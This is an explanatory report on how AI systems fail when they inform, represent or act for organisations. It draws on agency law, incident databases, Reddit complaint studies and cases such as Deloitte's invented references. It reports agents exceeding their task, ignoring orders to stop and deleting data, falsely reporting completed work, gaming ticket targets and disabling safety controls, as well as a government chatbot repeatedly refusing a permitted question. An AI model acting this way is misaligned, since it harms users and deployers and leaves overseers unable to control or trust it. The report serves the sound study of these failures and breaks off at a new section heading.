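# How AI systems fail when they inform, represent or act for organisations

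## What does it mean for AI to inform, represent or act for an organisation?

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer questions, to deal with customers in the organisation's name and, increasingly, to carry out transactions without staff involvement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, gives some typical uses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), such as handling customer queries, processing refunds, recommending products and running marketing campaigns. Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what text should come next. Language models make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does, and who bears it, depends heavily on the job the organisation has given the system.

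Such a system usually involves two organisations. The deployer, such as a shop, bank or hospital, uses the system. The vendor supplies the model or a product built on it.

An AI system can inform, represent or act for an organisation. The easiest way to tell these roles apart is by what has to happen before the system's mistake causes someone a loss.

In the *informing role*, the system gives information and a person decides whether to use it. A wrong answer does damage only if someone believes it and acts, or delays acting, because of it. Before that, the person may check the answer, ask a colleague or ignore it.

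In the *representing role* the system speaks in the organisation's name, so its words may commit the organisation. If a shop's assistant promises a refund, the shop may owe it even before the customer has relied on the promise. Whether it does depends on contract law, and the tests differ between legal systems. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) recounts the philosopher J. L. Austin's 1962 distinction between constative utterances, which make claims that are true or false, and performative utterances, which carry out acts that succeed or fail. The shop's assistant makes a claim when it says "The limit is 60 days" and performs an act when it says "We will refund you." The distinction is less clear in real conversations, because a customer who hears the limit from the shop's own assistant may well take it as an offer of terms.

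In the *acting role*, the system itself changes something, such as a payment, an order, a record or a file. It can cause harm even if nobody believes an answer or relies on a promise from it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal.

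### The furniture retailer

Suppose a furniture retailer accepts returns for 30 days. A customer buys a £900 sofa but no longer likes the colour. The sofa isn't faulty, so by this stage her only right to return it comes from the retailer's policy.

(a) On day 20 she asks the assistant on the retailer's website how long she has, and it replies that the limit is 60 days. She stops hurrying, and day 30 goes by. (b) On day 45 she comes back, and the assistant promises her a £900 refund. (c) In another version, the retailer has connected the assistant to its payment system, and the assistant itself issues such refunds to her and anyone else who asks.

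| What the assistant does | Who is harmed | Who can notice | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Informing: gives the limit as 60 days | The customer, if she waits past day 30 because of it | The customer, if she looks up the written policy; the retailer, if staff read the transcripts | Everything, up to day 30; after that she needs the retailer to make an exception |
| (b) Representing: promises £900 on day 45 | The retailer, if it has to pay; the customer, if it refuses | Both, once she claims: she has the promise in writing and staff have the order date | The retailer can still hold back the money, but perhaps not escape the debt |
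| (c) Acting: pays the £900 | The retailer, on every late refund | Nobody before the payment; afterwards, whoever checks refunds against order dates | The retailer can correct its own records, but has to get the money back from customers |

The column on noticing doesn't show who has an incentive to report the error. In (c), the people who know most about it are customers who have just received £900, and they have little reason to report it. In (a), the customer may discover the real limit, blame herself for not reading the receipt, and never complain. Only (b) reliably leads to a dispute, because two parties want opposite things and one of them has a transcript.

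### The machinery

A language model on its own turns text into text. Everything else an AI system does depends on what the deployer and vendor build around the model. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual arrangement, in which the system takes in instructions, fetches further context, processes the result, may take some action, and returns a response.

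The *standing instructions*, often called the system prompt, are text that the deployer writes in advance and the software gives the model in every conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI assistants can follow company rules in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with customer databases. In its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the shop's instructions require the assistant to establish who the customer is, to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, to invent no information or procedures, and to refuse requests that go against the policy. Our furniture retailer's instructions would include the 30-day limit among rules like these.

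*Retrieved documents* are passages that a search program finds in the organisation's files and adds to the model's input along with the question. When the customer asks about returns, the program finds the returns page and the model uses it to write an answer. If the program finds last year's page instead, the model may accurately repeat last year's limit.

*Tools* are functions in ordinary software that the model can call. The model writes out a request, such as the name of the refund function with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The shop in *τ-bench* has fifteen tools, seven of which can alter the database. An assistant with only the other eight could mislead a customer or over-promise, but it could not give her a refund.

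*Credentials* are the passwords, tokens or keys that let software use a system. The refund tool works because the payment system accepts the key sent with the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes between a user delegating some of their own access to an AI system and somebody issuing access to the AI system's own identity. The difference affects how large a mistake can be. An assistant using one shopper's login can reach that shopper's orders, while the retailer's assistant, with its own account, may be able to refund any order.

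A system that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools goes by the name *AI agent*.

### What a system is told and what it can reach

The instruction "Refund only within 30 days" is text in the model's input, so it makes a late refund less likely but still possible. A payment system can rule out late refunds by rejecting every refund dated after day 30, whatever the model writes.

Yao and colleagues' test includes some rules that the tools enforce and others that exist only in the written policy. If an assistant tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the booking tool does not enforce the airline's baggage allowances, and accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters. The airline policy in the successor test includes two warnings that the booking tool does not check the cancellation rules.

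Two papers give some indication of how much that gap matters in practice. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a run of the airline test with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and no outside check on its actions. In 54 of 100 episodes, the model made at least one change that it should not have made. In 35 of those it only added changes that did not belong, in 9 it used the right tools with the wrong details, and in 10 it did both. This count is broad because it includes any departure from the test's reference solution, even simple clumsiness. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counts only episodes in which a second model judged that an executed action broke the written policy. These made up 9.7% of episodes when the policy was the only restraint. The two figures are not directly comparable because the definitions and models differ, and both tests used simulated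 customers. Even so, a retailer that got 9.7% of its refund conversations wrong should notice within a week.

An AI system's access determines how much damage its errors can do. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches. Its owner has given it broad permission to write to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

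Granting the system fewer permissions is the obvious remedy, though it prevents only the misuse of what the deployer withholds. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent cannot misuse a credential that never enters the system, however cleverly the agent reasons. But an assistant with permission to refund up to £1,000 can still send £900 to the wrong person. A more basic limit is that an assistant needs no credential to write a sentence, so removing the refund tool prevents (c) and leaves (a) and (b) exactly as likely as before.

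Deployers often give agents more access than they need. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the demand for flexible agents tempts developers to hand over a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. A deployer can set finer limits on which tools the model sees, which steps justify using one, which recipient and amount a request may contain, how much data comes back, and how much power a helper agent inherits. Leaving the choice of tool to the model is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than the job needed in over 30% of cases.

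### Authority in law

Lawyers use the words "agent" and "authority" differently. In the common law of agency, one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another person or organisation (the *principal*) and can change the principal's legal position towards outsiders. For example, when a shop manager orders stock, the shop owes the supplier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that these rules are meant to let outsiders do business without first investigating who is ultimately responsible.

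*Actual authority* is power that the principal has in fact given. Some of it is express, and some is implied because no principal spells out everything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which draws mainly on Australian and English cases, explains that courts infer implied authority from such things as the agent's position, custom, and whatever is reasonably incidental to an express instruction. In the United States, under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want (Desai and Riedl, 2025, preprint). This test makes sense for a shop manager, but it is much less clear what it would mean for software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who instructs an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform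 within a few months. The instruction surely implies some limits on how the agent may do this, but the user has stated none.

*Apparent authority* (also called "ostensible authority" in English and Australian law) is power that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has, because of what the principal said or did. Suppose the furniture retailer privately tells a human clerk never to promise more than £500, then seats him at a desk under a sign reading "Refunds". He has no actual authority to promise £900, but he may have apparent authority, because a customer who doesn't know about the limit could reasonably conclude from the retailer's desk and sign that he can.

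A website assistant might be read the same way. Crockford and Ryan (2025), writing about English law in *AI agents*, imagine one instructed to handle queries and encourage sales. It offers a visitor a discount that the company would not normally give, and the visitor takes the offer as genuine because the assistant is on the company's own site. Crockford and Ryan think a court might find an agency relationship there, but say the courts have yet to test the idea properly.

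The main obstacle is that calling software an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in law. A human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, but *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software gives no such agreement. Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that both principal and agent must be persons, and that the American Restatement treats computer programs as mere instrumentalities, or tools. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, reached a compatible position for England and Wales in its July 2026 statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Society for Computers and Law reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* that, in the Taskforce's view, AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties or incur liability itself. Desai and Riedl (2026), in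 *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer not to apply agency law directly to software. They use it as a catalogue of harms to prevent, and rely for much of that prevention on software interfaces that restrict what a program can do.

The deployer is still responsible for the AI system. The CMA tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It is still unsettled how far the system's own acts can create binding obligations. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, disclosed that uncertainty to investors in a November 2026 filing that Blycha and colleagues quote.

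An assistant can therefore have access without legal authority, or the reverse. On day 45 the assistant in (c) holds a key that lets it pay £900, although nobody at the retailer decided that it should. The assistant in (b) has no key, but the retailer may still owe the £900.

### One product, several roles

In the earlier example, the customer opens the chat on day 45 and asks about the limit, and the assistant says it is 60 days (informing). She asks whether she can have a refund, and it promises her £900 (representing). If it has the refund tool, it calls the tool and reports that the money is on its way (acting). The exchange might take a minute, and nothing on her screen shows the change from one role to the next. The last message may be false, because a model can report a payment it never made. In that case no money has moved, and any harm again depends on her believing the message.

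The same model can also have different roles depending on where the deployer puts it. The law firm Ashfords, in *Agentic AI* (2026), contrasts a support assistant that summarises helpdesk tickets, which may be low risk, with the same assistant once it has authority to reject refund requests or explain cancellation rights. The furniture retailer could give its assistant only to shop staff, to look up policy quickly. The assistant would then inform the staff, and a person would speak to the customer. On the public website, it represents the retailer. A better model would misstate the limit less often in either place, but where the retailer puts the assistant determines whether a misstatement reaches a colleague who knows the policy or a customer who doesn't.

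Or the retailer could keep the refund tool and add an *approval gate*, a point where the system must stop until a person agrees. The assistant prepares the £900 refund, and a clerk clicks "approve" or "reject". For the payment, the assistant is back to informing, and the clerk is the person who has to believe it. If the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, the late refunds go out much as they did in (c).

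## What do incident records show about how these systems fail?

Most public evidence about AI failures comes from news reports and users' complaints. Incident databases collect the news reports, with a summary and links to the coverage for each event. In late 2026, two research groups sorted large numbers of these accounts by type of failure, one using incident databases and the other using Reddit.

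### Failures that reached the news

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, entries tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave them 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each one against its source reports and were left with 695 incidents after excluding 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it had caused no actual failure, or the failure did not arise between the system and the people dealing with it.

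They define an agent loosely, as any AI system that takes in inputs, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. The 695 incidents therefore include cases involving Alexa speakers, a Tesla on Autopilot and ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles.

Two of the researchers drafted categories from 200 random incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and reaches 1 when two coders always agree, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure. They also sampled 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of types is probably more reliable than the counts.

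Wang and colleagues also coded how much the system was doing on its own. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning that a person took part at each step where the system contributed. It was high in 242, meaning that the system took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or watched.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 261 |
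| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
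| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 | 54 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to other activities | 16 | 28 | 44 |
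| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent, or to bring in a person, does not work | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 | 38 |

The totals add up to 1,142 because one incident can show several failure modes. Boundary violation appears in just under 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. Unclear provenance appears in 41% of low-autonomy incidents and 17% of high-autonomy ones, while the lack of any chance to intervene appears in 1% and 22% respectively. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the size of such differences because the databases contain only published incidents.

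### The same failure at low and high autonomy

All twelve modes occur at both levels, but they take different forms. In two cases of boundary violation, the system did more than the user had asked. A student asked the image generator Playground AI to make her headshot more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The student could discard the offensive picture, but the journalist's card had been charged.

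An undetected error can affect a single report or many apps. An outside academic found invented references in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Lovable, a tool that builds websites and apps, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Stopping the system also becomes harder. The companion chatbot Replika continued its sexual advances after users rejected them, but that failure stayed within a conversation. When an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta alignment director's email in bulk, she repeatedly sent it commands to stop from her phone. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then she had lost more than 200 messages. The corpus also includes the removal from the gym waiting list as a case of no effective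 repair.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the deployer set up the system, as well as on the model. The examples support this. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have given the journalist a list of them.

The finding that all twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy is weaker than it sounds. The researchers built the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and some counts are very small, with only five cases of dependency at high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The high-autonomy group combines cases where the user approves a plan in advance with cases where the user sees only a summary afterwards, so the comparison can't show whether approval gates help.

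### Failures that users complain about

News reports tend to cover dramatic events. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched for everyday problems in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a *delegation failure* whenever the way an agent carried out a task departed from the user's expectations, even if it finished the task. They excluded service outages and tasks that were too hard for the model.

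They built a first list of categories from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for anything missing, which added six. The result is a taxonomy called MANDATE, with 23 categories in seven groups. The same model then labelled the whole collection. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the labels it gave were right on average across the categories, but it found only about two thirds of what the humans had found. It identified failures in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the total, and these contained 6,623 separate instances:

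- Termination and resource failure (29.0%): the agent runs on without progress, wastes time or money, or stops too early. One user's agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.
- Adherence failure (26.8%): the agent ignores an explicit instruction, departs from an agreed plan, or plans badly in the first place.
- Misrepresentation (17.3%): it gives a false account of what it did, which tools it has, the state of the files, or what a source contains.
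- Autonomy boundary failure (15.7%): it goes beyond the task, takes a serious step without asking, or disables a safety control. Asking permission too often also belongs here.
- Social norm violation (6.8%): it flatters the user, gives way when the user is wrong, or sounds surer than it should.
- Exposure of information (2.5%): it reveals data to people who should not have it. One agent responded with real customers' names and reservation times.
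- Deceptive optimisation (1.9%): it meets the target and misses the purpose, like the support agent that marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it.

These percentages are shares of complaints, and they are a poor guide to what users experience. Mittal and colleagues recruited 73 people who used agents often, 45% of them software engineers. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. Ranking the categories by the share of readers who said yes gave an order almost unrelated to the Reddit ranking (a correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery and apology, for instance, made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, yet 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it. Nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure of their own.

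### Severe failures and noticeable ones

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. Categories rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories (−1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other). Bypassing security controls scored 4.24 for severity and exposing information scored 4.14, while misstating which tools are available scored 1.83. Participants judged some failures both serious and hard to spot, including taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done, as when the assistant tells a customer her £900 is on its way but has paid nothing.

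The participants gave opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether they could catch the failures in practice. Unfamiliarity may also account for some of the correlation. People who had never encountered a failure generally rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had, and few had encountered the most serious ones (5 of 17 for bypassing security and 1 of 14 for exposing information). But people can only report failures they noticed, so those low figures may partly reflect how hard such failures are to notice. The study can't separate the two explanations.

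Participants also described how they would prevent a repeat. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common suggestion was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of suggestions. This is easy and often sensible, but in 13.0% of the Reddit instances the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated orders to change nothing.

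### The failures by role

This report sorts the failures below into the three roles from the previous section, placing each in the role where it does harm most directly. Neither study uses these roles.

| Role | Modes in Wang and colleagues | Groups in Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Unclear provenance; undetected failure; dependency | Misrepresentation; social norm violation |
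| Representing | Unclear agent role | No group of its own |
| Acting | Boundary violation; insufficient control; no timely intervention; overextended authority; limited visibility | Termination and resource failure; adherence failure; autonomy boundary failure; deceptive optimisation |
| Any role | Behavioural drift; failed intervention or handoff; no effective repair | Exposure of information |

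The boundaries between these categories are rough. An error can go undetected in a report or in a payment run, and many of the low-autonomy boundary violations happened in chat.

The representing row is nearly empty, mostly because of who supplied the evidence. The Reddit posters were generally writing about agents they had deployed themselves. A shopper who receives a false promise from a retailer's assistant is more likely to complain to the retailer than to post on Reddit. The databases do contain such cases. In one, a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a company policy, which Wang and colleagues treat as an unclear agent role. But their failure modes describe what people could see, stop or undo, and neither taxonomy has a category for a promise the organisation never authorised. Court and tribunal decisions are a better source on such promises.

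### Why the counts are not failure rates

The number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They give the example of American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third even though database entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' products.

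Before an incident enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and disclose it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Of the furniture retailer's three mistakes, the broken promise is the most likely to be included, because it is the most likely to end in a dispute.

A more specialised collection has the same problem. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogue 487 disclosures about AI agents and similar systems. (They acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents.) In 380 of the records the system itself acted, and in 36 a person acted on its output. The registry only includes cases that involve an agent-specific mechanism, such as tool use or document retrieval. This excludes many ordinary wrong answers, so the counts don't reliably show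 whether systems fail more often when they act than when they inform.

Among the generative systems that acted, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, against 8% of those on assistants. These percentages are a poor measure of how much autonomy raises the risk of harm, because the records came from different sources. Researchers demonstrating a weakness or reporting it to the vendor, which rarely hurts anyone, produced 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. In failures that involved no attacker, harm occurred in all 4 assistant cases and 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones, so the gap disappears, though the numbers are very small.

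The registry is more useful as evidence that a failure can happen at all. Of its 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved real harm. A deployer that tests its system only against hostile inputs will miss these failures.

Incident databases also cover failures unevenly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate risk disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of incidents involving children, points out that a single product can generate many entries. Mistakes that staff catch internally seldom appear anywhere.

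The mix of cases also makes these records harder to apply for an organisation deciding whether to use one of these systems. Wang and colleagues' totals combine business software with companion chatbots and household speakers, and do not separate organisational from consumer use. Three coding communities supplied 74% of the Reddit posts that described a failure. Programmers give their agents long tasks and monitor what they spend, which may be why running on without progress is the most commonly reported failure. A customer-service assistant that answers in two sentences has less opportunity to fail that way.

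The databases also omit much of what a deployer would want to know. Wang and colleagues report that neither of their two sources records how autonomous the system was, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could reverse the result, or who was harmed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect far more detailed data on their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse it while it stays internal. The furniture retailer, for example, knows how many refund conversations its assistant has held, and could estimate the assistant's error rate by checking a random sample of them against the written policy and the order dates.

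## How do systems that answer questions go wrong?

If the furniture retailer's assistant gives the returns limit as 60 days, the error could have several causes. The assistant may have had no information about the limit and produced a plausible number. The search program may have fetched last year's returns page. Or 60 days may be the limit for mattresses, and the assistant left out that condition. Each cause needs a different fix, even though the customer sees the same answer.

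### Guessing

A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrications to the way developers train and grade models. A model can learn grammar from patterns in text, but it cannot work out the publisher of an obscure book from those patterns. When a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones.

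Grading then makes the problem worse. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and declining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. If the test instead deducted *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess would score *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A retailer whose customers can lose £900 by missing a deadline would presumably want a substantial penalty.

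Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few specialised tests for fabrication would leave the incentive to guess in place. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of four long-standing tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) gives credit for declining to answer. A blind guess on a four-option question scores a quarter of a point on average.

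It is less clear how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but did not run an experiment to separate the two. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to find the fact in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

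There is some evidence that training incentives affect how often models answer wrongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Some fabrication may be unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of it across all possible inputs. The proof doesn't give an error rate for any particular kind of question. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are to be right.

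### Deloitte's invented references

AI systems can introduce fabrications during work that nobody thinks of as answering a question. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the IT system behind Australia's welfare compliance rules under a A$440,000 contract. The department that commissioned the review had assessed and approved an AI tool for analysing the system's code, but the review also contained invented references, which came from a more routine task.

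In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used AI tools at the end of the project to prepare the report for publication. Staff entered the source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete them in the required style. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. A model asked to "complete" a citation may guess any details it doesn't have.

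The results looked like ordinary references. Two gave a publisher and a year for books supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, knew her work. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, he had never heard of one of the books, and its title was outside her field. Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

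The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge. Rudge told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that this was more serious than the academic references because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report. The invented quotation is the same kind of error as the invented cases that lawyers have cited in court.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its checking. In its September letter, the firm said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October 2025 Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Either way, somebody has to look for a cited book to find out that it was invented, because checking the reference list for style will not reveal this.

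A corrected report replaced the original on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The new version also removed the judge's quotation and disclosed the use of generative AI. Deloitte maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the price, according to the Greens in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

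The AI's role throughout was to inform, because Deloitte's staff could have rejected its text. Once they put the firm's name on the report, readers had much less reason to suspect a fabrication.

### The wrong document

Deployers often try to reduce guessing by having the model answer from retrieved documents, as the UK government does with its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the system first filters the website's content to favour authoritative and current pages, and splits the pages into sections. It then searches for sections close in meaning to the user's question and reorders them, giving some types of document more weight.

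Searching by meaning works well when customers say "send back" and the policy says "return". It is much worse at distinguishing this year's returns page from last year's, because the two pages mean almost the same thing. This is why GOV.UK Chat also needs the filter and the weighting.

A wrong fee from Google shows what an out-of-date answer can look like. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone planning a small charity searches for the cost of setting it up, and Google's AI overview gives £40 by post or £13 online. The department pointed out that incorporating a company had cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026. The example doesn't show where the wrong figures came from, but an old page is an obvious possibility.

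Documents can also contradict each other. If the retailer never deleted a Christmas promotion with a 60-day limit, the search may return both the promotion and the current 30-day policy. The model then has to choose between them, perhaps without any dates to show which one applies. Deleting the promotion is more reliable than instructing the model to be careful.

Sometimes the right document isn't in the collection. Tax Adviser notes that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance and leaves out the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, so it can miss rules that appear only there.

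### The missing condition

An answer can be accurate but incomplete, and so mislead. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a test of GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. The testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their winter heating payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct for someone whose pension is their only income, but the rule depends on total taxable income, and anyone above £35,000 may have to repay. The answer then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would miss that.

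A human adviser would probably have asked about other income. GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous, but this query looks complete unless you know which facts matter.

LITRG also asked the chatbot whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax. The chatbot said it would not. This was wrong because it left out the general rule that a gift is treated as a disposal at market value, which means tax may be due.

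The fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar problem with geography. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Several models gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Models can also invent conditions. In a test by the Open Data Institute, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrongly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. People who believe an invented condition may never submit an application, and then there is no rejection to reveal the mistake.

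*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes of AI systems answering questions on Chinese law into 27 types. Nineteen concern the law or the facts, such as inventing a source, applying a real source wrongly, confusing which source ranks higher, getting a deadline wrong or ignoring an exception. The other eight concern how the system reached its answer, such as misreading a search result or reaching a conclusion too early. Under this scheme, an assistant that retrieves the right returns page but ignores the line about mattresses has ignored an exception, and improving its search would not fix that error. None of the 27 types covers a doubtful answer given in confident wording.

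### Wording that hides doubt

Readers judge an answer partly by how sure it sounds, but training can make that a poor guide to accuracy. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a model more for a plausible fabrication than for admitting that it doesn't know. *I-CALM* (2026) also cites research in which this type of training increased overconfident language.

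Asking a system to be more cautious can make it refuse questions that people need answered. Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It repeatedly declined to answer, even after she rephrased the question as it suggested. The chatbot did not mislead her, but it left her without the answer she needed.

### One source, thousands of answers

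Human staff also give wrong answers, but their mistakes are usually more varied. Suppose the retailer has 100 clerks, each with an independent 3% chance of misremembering the returns limit, and each clerk answers 100 customers. On average, 300 of the 10,000 customers hear the wrong limit, and more than 1,000 are very unlikely to. Now suppose one assistant answers all 10,000 from a single page, which has a 3% chance of being wrong. The average is still 300, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

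A customer who doubts a clerk can also ring back and get a different one, who may disagree. If a system answers from a faulty page, asking again tends to bring the same answer, which the customer may take as confirmation. But the retailer can fix every later answer by correcting the page once, which is easier than retraining three clerks it hasn't identified.

This example is simplified. Clerks share manuals and training, so some of their mistakes coincide, and a model can give different answers from the same page. Errors are most likely to be identical when the fault is in the source. A fault in the search or the writing may produce answers that vary from one customer to the next, which makes the problem harder to reproduce.

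### New York City's MyCity chatbot

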